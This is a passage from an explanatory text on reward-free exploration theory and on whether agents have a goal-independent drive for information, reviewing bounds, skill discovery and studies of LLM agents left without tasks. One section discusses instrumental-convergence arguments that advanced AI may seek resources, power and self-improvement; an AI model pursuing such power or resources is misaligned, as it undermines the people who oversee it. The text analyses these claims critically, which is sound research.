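or 400 billion episodes. The theorem also has a second term, $S^4 A H^7 / \epsilon$, which is negligible only for tiny errors. In this example it is 100,000 times larger than the leading term, and the leading term takes over only when $\epsilon$ is below about one in a million. Both terms cover the worst possible environment, so an agent in an ordinary one may need far fewer episodes.

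### Why neglected states cannot matter

The algorithm has four steps:

1. For each state and each step of the episode, it invents a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step. It trains on this reward and keeps all the policies it tried.
2. It picks policies at random from this collection, runs them and records the results. Each policy acts randomly once it reaches its target.
3. It estimates from the records how often each action leads from one state to another.
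4. When a reward function arrives, it computes the best policy for this estimated environment.

The first step resembles an autotelic agent with every state in its goal space.

Some states are nearly out of reach whatever the agent does, so it can't collect much data about them. But they can't contribute much reward either. If even the best policy reaches a state only once in a million episodes, rewards from then on can add at most 0.00001 to the average total. The proof ignores every state that no policy can reach at a given step with a probability of at least

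$$\delta = \frac{\epsilon}{2SH^2},$$

which is 5 in a million here. Together, the ignored states can change the estimated total reward of any policy by at most $H^2 S \delta = \epsilon/2$, whatever the reward function.

In the data, each action in each of the other states appears at least $1/(2SAH)$ times as often as the policy most likely to reach that state would visit it. In the example, this fraction is 1 in 8,000, so if that policy reaches a state in 80% of episodes, each action there appears in at least 1 in 10,000 recorded episodes.

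With enough episodes, the estimated environment predicts nearly the right total reward for every policy under every reward function. Suppose every prediction is within 0.05 of the true total and the best policy earns 6. That policy's predicted total is then at least 5.95. The policy with the highest prediction must also be predicted to earn at least 5.95, so it actually earns at least 5.90.

Exploring with random actions has no such guarantee. If an agent must choose correctly among four actions ten times in a row to reach a state, random actions will get it there about once in a million episodes, while a good policy might get it there every time.

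### The extra price of not knowing the reward

Jin and colleagues also proved that every algorithm with this guarantee needs at least on the order of $H^2 S^2 A / \epsilon^2$ episodes in the worst case. If the agent knows the reward in advance, on the order of $H^2 S A / \epsilon^2$ episodes is enough. Not knowing the reward therefore multiplies the number of episodes by a factor of $S$, which in the example raises it from 4 million to 400 million.

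To see where this factor comes from, suppose that pulling a lever sends the agent to one of 100 rooms at random. If the agent knows which rooms will contain a reward, it only has to estimate the share of pulls that lead to those rooms. If it doesn't know, it needs an accurate estimate for every combination of rooms that might contain a reward later. This takes about 100 times as many pulls, because small errors about individual rooms can add up.

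By these figures, exploring without a reward takes less data than collecting new data for each task once there are more than about 100 tasks. The agent can need less data if someone lists the possible tasks beforehand. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) gives an algorithm for cases where the list of possible reward functions is known and not too long. The factor of $S$ then disappears from the leading term, even though the agent doesn't know which reward function it will get. The full reduction requires $\epsilon$ to be well below $1/(SH)$, which is 0.001 in the example.

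This is a theoretical argument for narrowing an agent's goal space to tasks people are likely to set, as OMNI tries to do with a language model. The guarantee doesn't cover tasks outside the list.

### Tighter bounds, and a trap in comparing them

Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration*, replaced the separate training for each state with a single measure of uncertainty. Their agent calculates an upper limit on how wrong its predictions could be for any policy and any reward function. In simplified form, the limit is

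$$E_h(s,a) = \frac{cH}{\sqrt{n_h(s,a)}} + \sum_{s'} \hat{p}_h(s' \mid s,a) \max_b E_{h+1}(s',b),$$

where $n_h(s,a)$ is how often the agent has tried action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, and $\hat{p}_h$ is the estimated probability of moving to state $s'$. The factor $c$ depends mainly on the number of states and the confidence required. The first term measures uncertainty about the current action, and the second adds the greatest uncertainty that the agent could encounter afterwards.

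The agent always takes the action with the highest limit, and stops exploring when the limit at the start of an episode falls to $\epsilon/2$. Like Plan2Explore, it seeks uncertainty, but it stops when further data could no longer make an important difference for any reward function.

The table compares the bounds for environments in which actions can have different effects at different steps of an episode.

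| Result | Order of episodes | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, leading term | $H^5 S^2 A / \epsilon^2$ | 400 billion |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | $H^4 S^2 A / \epsilon^2$ | 40 billion |
| Ménard and colleagues (2021) | $H^3 S^2 A / \epsilon^2$ | 4 billion |
| Lower bound by Ridel and Cohen | $H^3 S^2 A / \epsilon^2$ | 4 billion |

The last two rows match, so no algorithm can improve on the 2021 result by more than constant and logarithmic factors. Jin and colleagues' lower bound is smaller by a factor of $H$ because it also holds for environments that work the same way at every step, where there is less to learn.

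Papers also scale rewards differently. Zhang, Du and Ji (2020), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning*, report a bound of $S^2 A / \epsilon^2$, in which $H$ appears only in logarithms. But they limit the total reward in an episode to 1, while the other papers allow a total of $H$. When $H$ is 10, an error of 0.1 on the other papers' scale is 0.01 on theirs, so their formula gives 400 million episodes, not the 4 million it would give if 0.1 were used unconverted. On the other papers' scale, their bound is $H^2 S^2 A / \epsilon^2$, which matches Jin and colleagues' lower bound for environments that work the same way at every step.

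### Four conditions

The guarantee requires a finite environment, since the agent has to count what happens in each state. The environment must also work the same way in both phases. ULEE's test worlds break this condition because each has its own hidden rules, so Pappalardo's agent had to explore again after the self-directed phase.

The reward must depend on states that the agent observes. A reward for opening a drawer and then closing it doesn't qualify unless the state includes whether the drawer has been opened.

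Finally, the agent needs enough computing power to plan. Planning is easy in a small environment. In the example, it means working through a table of about 400,000 probabilities.

### What fails with camera images

An agent that learns from camera images rarely sees exactly the same image twice, so it learns almost nothing from its counts. The bounds also become too large to be useful. With a million distinct images and the other numbers unchanged, even the lower bound of $H^2 S^2 A / \epsilon^2$ is 40 quadrillion episodes.

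The condition on rewards often fails too, since a single image can't show speed. Exact planning is infeasible, so agents like LEXA train neural networks to approximate it. Images make every requirement harder to meet except the one that the environment stay the same.

One alternative to the finite table is to assume that $d$ known features describe each state and action, and that the rewards and the probabilities of what happens next are linear in these features. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) proved a bound of $d^3 H^6 / \epsilon^2$ under this assumption, however many states there are. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reduced the bound to $d^2 H^5 / \epsilon^2$. The paper also showed that knowing the reward in advance can't reduce the $d^2$ in the worst case,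 because the agent may have to explore every feature anyway.

The features must describe how the environment works. Wang and colleagues proved that if only the best achievable future reward is linear in the features, preparing for an unknown reward can take exponentially many episodes, even in a deterministic environment. A polynomial number is enough in such environments if the reward is known. Features learned by neural networks are not guaranteed to satisfy these assumptions, and Steier (2026) warns in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that applying the linear bounds to neural networks can create false confidence.

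Another approach assumes that a few hidden states produce all the images, and that each image can come from only one of them. The number of episodes needed then depends on the number of hidden states and on how many ways of decoding the images the agent has to consider, not on the number of images. But the computation can still be too hard. *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2024) constructs environments where, under a cryptographic assumption, exploring takes much more computation than the corresponding prediction problem. Natural images may be easier than these artificial cases.

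*Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (Rohatgi and Foster, 2025) showed that, under a mild condition, an agent can explore such environments efficiently if and only if it can efficiently learn to predict a quantity that depends on the hidden states behind two images. If it can return directly to any situation it has seen, learning to predict from one image at a time is enough. This suggests that Go-Explore's saved states may reduce the computation needed to explore, as well as the number of steps.

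### Skills as a starting point

Jin and colleagues' agent plans a new policy for each reward function, whereas skill-discovery methods like DIAYN prepare a set of policies in advance. In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach and colleagues analysed an idealised version of these methods by looking at how much time each policy spends in each state.

Suppose there are three rooms, A, B and C. A policy's shares of time in them add up to 1, so each policy is a point in a triangle. The layout makes some points impossible. The agent can mix any two policies, so the possible points form a convex polygon. For any reward that depends only on the room, one of the corners is a best policy, and every corner is best for some reward.

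Here is an invented polygon with four corners. The last column shows the average reward when each step gives a reward of 1 in room A, 0 in room B and 0.8 in room C.

| Policy | Time in A | Time in B | Time in C | Learned as a skill | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | Yes | 0 |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 100% | Yes | 0.8 |
| 3 | 60% | 40% | 0% | Yes | 0.6 |
| 4 | 50% | 0% | 50% | No | 0.9 |

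Skill discovery looks for policies that are as far as possible from their own average. It measures distance by

$$D(\rho \,\|\, \rho_0) = \sum_s \rho(s) \log \frac{\rho(s)}{\rho_0(s)},$$

where $\rho(s)$ is a policy's share of time in state $s$ and $\rho_0(s)$ is the average share. In this example, the best choice uses policies 1, 2 and 3 with weights of 34%, 43% and 23%. On average, they spend 14% of the time in A and 43% in each of the other rooms. All three are at a distance of 0.84 from this average. Policy 4 is only 0.71 away, so the method leaves it out, even though it is the best policy for the reward in the table.

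The gap can be much larger in bigger environments. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the method finds at most $S$ different skills, except in special cases where distances coincide, while the polygon can have up to $A^S$ corners. For 100 states and 4 actions, that is at most 100 skills for up to about $10^{60}$ corners.

The average of the skills is nevertheless the best starting point for the worst-case reward. Eysenbach and colleagues define the penalty for adapting to a reward as the reward the agent still misses afterwards, plus the distance $D$ it had to move from its starting point. The worst-case reward is the one that makes this penalty largest. The average of the skills keeps the worst-case penalty lowest because its farthest corner is nearer than that of any other starting point. In the example, its worst-case penalty is 0.84, compared with 1.10 for starting with equal time in every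 room, so covering all states equally isn't always the best preparation.

This result assumes that the agent can directly change how much time it spends in each state. A real agent can only change its actions, and it has to learn where they lead, which may itself require exploration. The theorem therefore doesn't show that DIAYN's skills are the best preparation for an ordinary learning algorithm.

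Eysenbach and colleagues also give a small example in which policies trained to repeat single transitions miss the best policy for a reward that two states share. Jin and colleagues' algorithm practises similarly narrow goals, but it uses the practice to collect data and then plans afresh, so it can handle every reward. When planning is feasible, this is a good reason to keep the data or a world model instead of relying on finished skills.

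*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to *empowerment*, which measures how much an agent could influence its future state. An agent that can reliably reach any of eight distinct states has an empowerment of 3 bits. In finite environments, higher empowerment guarantees a greater minimum benefit from adapting to an unknown reward, if the reward is equally likely to point in any direction.

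The guarantee can fail if some kinds of reward are more likely than others, or if the states are continuous. For example, a robot that can place its finger in a thousand distinguishable positions within one millimetre has high empowerment, but a reward that changes smoothly with position would be nearly the same at all of them.

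## Whether these agents have a drive for information that is independent of goals

Kaufmann and colleagues' agent stops exploring once more data could no longer make an important difference to any reward. An agent with a drive for information would keep exploring, whether or not it had a use for what it found. The two behave alike while information is useful, so a test to distinguish them has to make information useless, or make the agent give up reward to get it, and check whether the agent still explores.

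### Three explanations for the same search

Suppose a robot opens every drawer in a kitchen. Its designers may have rewarded it for gaining information, as Sekar and colleagues did by rewarding disagreement between predictors. It may need information for its current goal, such as finding a spoon. Or it may have learned to search, perhaps because searching helped in earlier tasks, and kept the habit after its goal changed.

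An agent has learned a drive for information only if its habit of seeking information persists when its goal changes. Designers can also keep an agent searching, whatever its task, by leaving a reward for searching switched on, but in that case the drive comes from the designers.

| Explanation | If information is free but useless | If information costs more than it is worth | What ends the search |
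|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for information | Searches while things are new | Searches if the reward exceeds the cost | Removing the reward, or running out of new things |
| Needed for the current goal | Has no preference | Does not search | Finding what the goal requires |
| Learned habit | Searches | Searches, at least at first | Further training in which searching does not pay |

Making an agent give up reward for information is a better test than making the information useless. An agent with no preference may enter an empty room for no reason, but it would not give up reward to do so.

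Some earlier experiments come close to these tests. The noisy television slowed down agents with a curiosity reward, although watching it did not help them reach their goal. In Pitfall, exploring further would have led to large rewards, but small penalties kept ordinary agents near the start. Any tendency they had to explore was therefore too weak to outweigh the penalties.

### What a look behind a door is worth

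In decision theory, the value of information is the amount by which it improves the result an agent can expect:

$$V = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u \mid a, x]\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[u \mid a],$$

where $x$ is what the agent learns, $a$ is the action it then chooses and $u$ is how good the result is for its goal. The first term is the expected result if the agent learns $x$ before acting, and the second is the expected result if it acts on what it already knows.

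Suppose a prize worth 1 lies behind one of two equally likely doors, and looking reduces the agent's reward by 0.2. Without looking, the agent picks the right door half the time, so its expected reward is 0.5. After looking, it always gets the prize, so $V$ is 0.5 and looking gives a net gain of 0.3. Now suppose the agent's goal is to stay put, for which it gets a reward of 1. What is behind the doors doesn't affect what it should do, so $V$ is 0 and looking gives a net loss of 0.2.

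The look reveals exactly one bit in both cases. Information gain measures how much the agent learns, while the value of information depends on the agent's goal and what it already believes. If the agent that wants the prize is already 90% sure where it is, $V$ falls to 0.1 and the agent loses 0.1 by taking the same look.

A designer could make the stationary agent look by adding a bonus of 0.3 for new information, so that each look gains a net 0.1. An agent with a learned habit would look without any bonus and end up with 0.8 instead of 1. The most reward it would give up for a look would measure how strong the habit was.

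### Why most goals call for some information

According to a well-known argument about advanced AI, agents with very different goals have reasons to do many of the same things. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) called these common tendencies "drives" and expected sufficiently advanced systems of any design to have them unless someone explicitly counteracted them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he named space, time, free energy and matter as resources that help with almost every goal. He did not list information, but it is part of his argument about self-improvement, because he expected such systems to study themselves carefully before changing their own software and to try to learn faster.

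In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that better reasoning and knowledge help with a wide range of goals, so agents will tend to value many kinds of information as a means. He added that, in the standard model, information never has negative value but has no value if it will never affect a decision. It can also take time, effort and storage space, and an agent with reliable advisers may need little knowledge of its own. His example from nature is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its brain.

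Bostrom also objected to the word "drive" because it suggests the kind of urge that people feel and sometimes resist. Most people have good reasons to file a tax return, whatever their other goals, but few people would say they have a drive to do it.

An invented example shows how much the argument depends on what the agent loses by gathering information. Two doors lead to outcomes A and B, and the agent doesn't know which leads where. Its goals are random, so the value it places on each outcome is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Looking first lets it choose the better outcome instead of guessing, which raises the value it can expect by half the difference between the two. If it loses nothing by looking, practically every such agent benefits. If looking reduces the value it receives by 0.05, 81% of agents still benefit, and at a reduction of 0.2, only 36% do.

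Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming that a cost is low already assumes something about the agent's goals. Gallow therefore lets an agent have preferences about everything that happens, including how it reaches an outcome. In the example, the agent might value outcome A differently depending on whether it looked first. If all four combinations of outcome and whether the agent looked have independent random values, a free look is better for about 71% of agents instead of nearly all.

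That is still a clear majority, and it fits Gallow's result that random goals favour choices that leave more choices for later. But Gallow finds no general bias towards cognitive enhancement. An agent that only has to fetch milk as soon as possible has no reason to improve its mind first, because this would delay the milk.

An agent may even have reason to give up resources to avoid information. In one of Gallow's examples, a predictor that is never wrong gives an agent 100 paperclips in advance if it foresees that the agent will later hand over 1. The agent can give up 90 paperclips to avoid hearing the prediction. If it hears the prediction, it will see no point in handing over the 1, so the predictor will have foreseen this and given it nothing. If it stays ignorant and treats its own choice as evidence of the prediction, it will hand over the 1 and finish with 9. An agent that could bind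 itself in advance to hand over the paperclip would finish with 99 without needing to avoid the information. This is one of the exceptions Bostrom allowed for, since his claim that information never hurts assumes that other agents can't read the agent's mind.

Other philosophers have questioned whether we can infer what an agent will do from what would help it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank for it because he has other goals too. Similarly, an agent might benefit from knowing what is in every drawer and still not open them. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that the leading accounts of what it means to "promote" a goal don't support the alarming forms of the argument, in which almost any goal gives a highly intelligent agent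 reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources. The claim that an agent will have a modest tendency to look before choosing is much weaker than this.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the original argument. He treats information as one way for an agent to increase its power to achieve its goals, and concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power helps with most goals. He adds that this may be of limited use for predicting behaviour, because it is often impossible to tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing its goals.

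Even if the argument is entirely right, it doesn't establish a drive for information that is independent of goals. Many goals would give an agent a reason to seek information, but each agent's reason would still come from its own goal. In the two-door example, an agent that earns 1 for staying put has no reason to seek information.

### What is still running when the task arrives

Whether an agent can go on seeking information once it has a task depends on which parts of the system the researchers leave running.

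| System | What guided exploration | What runs on the external task |
|---|---|---|
| Plan2Explore | Reward for disagreement between predictors | A policy trained on the task |
| LEXA | Reward for disagreement between predictors | The achiever alone |
| RATs | A formula favouring new tasks of medium difficulty | Programs for the given task and a frozen skill library |
| DAEDALUS | A language model that explored and wrote tasks | A solver with frozen written advice |
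| Parisi and colleagues' agent | Reward for rare changes | Fixed exploratory preferences and growing task preferences |
| ULEE | Practice on hidden goals | The same policy, which goes on searching |

Plan2Explore, LEXA and RATs therefore have no separate source of curiosity during the test, but the experiments can't show whether their exploring parts would have kept exploring when that hurt performance on the task. If LEXA's explorer had been left running, it would still have earned its own reward, so even persistent exploration would have resulted from the designers' choices.

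RATs and DAEDALUS still gather information during the tests because their tasks require it. The robot looks for the objects it has to move, and the solver reads the contents of an app.

DAEDALUS also stores written advice that works somewhat like a habit. For example, its advice to check every project in the to-do app can make the agent gather more information long after the practice task that produced the advice. But this advice is about a particular app, and deleting the sentence would remove the habit.

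Parisi and colleagues' agent comes closer to having a general tendency, since it carries its preference for rare changes into new environments. But the researchers froze this preference and let the task preferences become stronger than it, so the result doesn't show that the preference would persist if exploring became heavily penalized.

### Did ULEE learn a drive?

ULEE is the best candidate for a learned drive for information because its policy searches for unknown goals without any exploration reward. Every environment it practised in contained a hidden goal, so it had little chance to learn when searching is pointless.

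Thorstad describes a case in which a means became an end under similar conditions. An agent that had learned to open chests with keys later collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Searching could likewise become an end for ULEE. Thorstad replies that such mistakes should become rarer as systems become more capable and train in a wider range of environments. That reply is less reassuring for ULEE, whose policy has only about 1.7 million parameters and trained entirely in small grid worlds.

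Still, ULEE's behaviour so far is consistent with an ordinary search for reward. Later successes earn less reward, and another 64 steps of searching in a 256-step episode lowers the reward by about 0.23. Searching therefore helps when the goal's location is unknown, but going straight to the goal earns more once the location is known. ULEE also improved over successive episodes on the same task, which required using what it had found and not just looking for new things.

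The training also gave little weight to knowledge that might be useful much later. With Pappalardo's discount factor of 0.99, a reward 256 steps in the future counts for only about 8% of an immediate one. The policy therefore had a strong incentive to find the current goal soon, but little incentive to learn about the rest of the environment for later episodes. What it looked for also depended on how Pappalardo had defined a goal, which suggests it was searching for the kinds of change that used to earn rewards rather than for information in general.

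None of this rules out a learned habit of exploring. Each episode ends when the policy reaches the goal, so the policy never could keep exploring afterward. Every test that Pappalardo reports also had a goal worth finding. On tasks where the policy never earned a reward, it still made sense to keep searching, because the goal might have been in the next room.

None of the experiments on LEXA, RATs, DAEDALUS or ULEE rewarded an agent for ignoring something new. To test ULEE this way, researchers could let the episode continue after a success and give the policy a small reward for each step it stands still. They could then place a familiar room and an unseen room at the same distance from the agent. A policy that moved only out of habit would enter both equally often, while one with a drive for information would give up more reward to enter the unseen room than the familiar one.

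ULEE's policy has never earned anything for standing still, so at first it might keep searching only because it hadn't learned how the new reward works. Researchers would have to let it practise with the new reward and compare it with a policy trained from scratch. Extra searching that disappeared after a few attempts would have been a leftover habit, but the case for a drive would be much stronger if the searching persisted through long practice in which it always lost reward.

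### Language models with no task

A language model could have learned a tendency to explore from human writing or from later training. Two studies gave language-model agents no task and recorded what they did, but in neither study did the agents have to give anything up to get information.

In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) built an agent on Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters. The agent could list, read and write files, run code and store notes for later sessions. When it received no task from a user, it had to propose one and then solve it. The researchers also used the system prompt to encourage the agent to be curious, explore its surroundings and understand the files it found.

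Without this encouragement, the agent didn't decide to look through the files. With it, the agent often got stuck rereading the same files. Rereading a file produces almost no new information, so the agent was following an instruction to explore without exploring effectively. Its own projects included a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs for checking square numbers, which are common exercises in the text such models train on. It also repeated tasks when it forgot to record that it had done them. Storing each task with its actions and outcome produced the greatest variety.

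When given a vague request, the agent sometimes failed because it gave up early or didn't look around enough to work out what the user meant. This is evidence against a general drive for information in this model, since it gathered too little even when a goal called for it. But Nachkov and colleagues report only qualitative observations, and the model was far smaller than the leading models of its time. They suggest training agents specifically to explore productively and choose their own tasks.

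In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) tested six much stronger models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google. Each had three runs of ten cycles. At the end of each cycle, the agent wrote a note that it received at the start of the next. It could store memories and send messages to a human operator, who replied but usually didn't start conversations. It had no internet access and couldn't run code.

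Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns:

| Pattern | Runs | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out projects | 7 | All runs of GPT-5 and o3, one of Grok 4 |
| Experimenting on its own behaviour | 4 | Two runs of Claude Sonnet 4, one each of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 |
| Philosophising about its own nature | 7 | All runs of Claude Opus 4.1, two of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one each of Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 |

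In one project, o3 began with ant colonies, devised a search algorithm in which simulated ants leave warning signals, and wrote a program to test it. It then looked for bugs by reasoning through the code, because it could not run the program. In one experiment, Gemini predicted that it would begin the next cycle by messaging the operator. Instead, it read its stored description of itself, and it revised the experiment to predict only the type of action.

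Gemini's experiment looks like a search for information, because the agent made a prediction that could have been wrong and then checked it. But the system prompt described every agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore. The operator also told Gemini that the purpose was to see what an agent investigates when free to choose. The agents had no task, but they were told to explore, so their behaviour can't show that they would have explored without being told to.

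The setting also offered little to discover. Apart from observing its own behaviour, an agent could get new information only by asking the operator. Claude Sonnet 4 sent an average of 8.3 messages per run and o3 sent 0.7, so o3 produced its research projects almost entirely from information it already had. An agent can write at length about ants or consciousness without reducing uncertainty about the world. No agent asked for more capabilities, such as access to outside sources, though one with a strong drive for information might have. This is weak evidence against such a drive, because the agents had only ten cycles and the prompt didn't offer more capabilities.

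Some models were strikingly consistent, but each model was run only three times, and Szeider used settings that limit how much a model's output varies. The settings don't fully explain the other models' consistency, because Grok 4 showed all three patterns under the most restrictive setting. Szeider attributes the patterns mainly to training on human writing and doesn't interpret them as signs of self-awareness.

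A stronger version of the experiment would leave exploration out of the prompt and charge the agents for each new fact. Half the agents could receive a task that requires the facts, and half a task that doesn't. If the agents bought facts only when their task required them, the purchases would be a means to a goal. Agents with a drive for information would keep buying facts even when they understood the charge and had no use for the facts.
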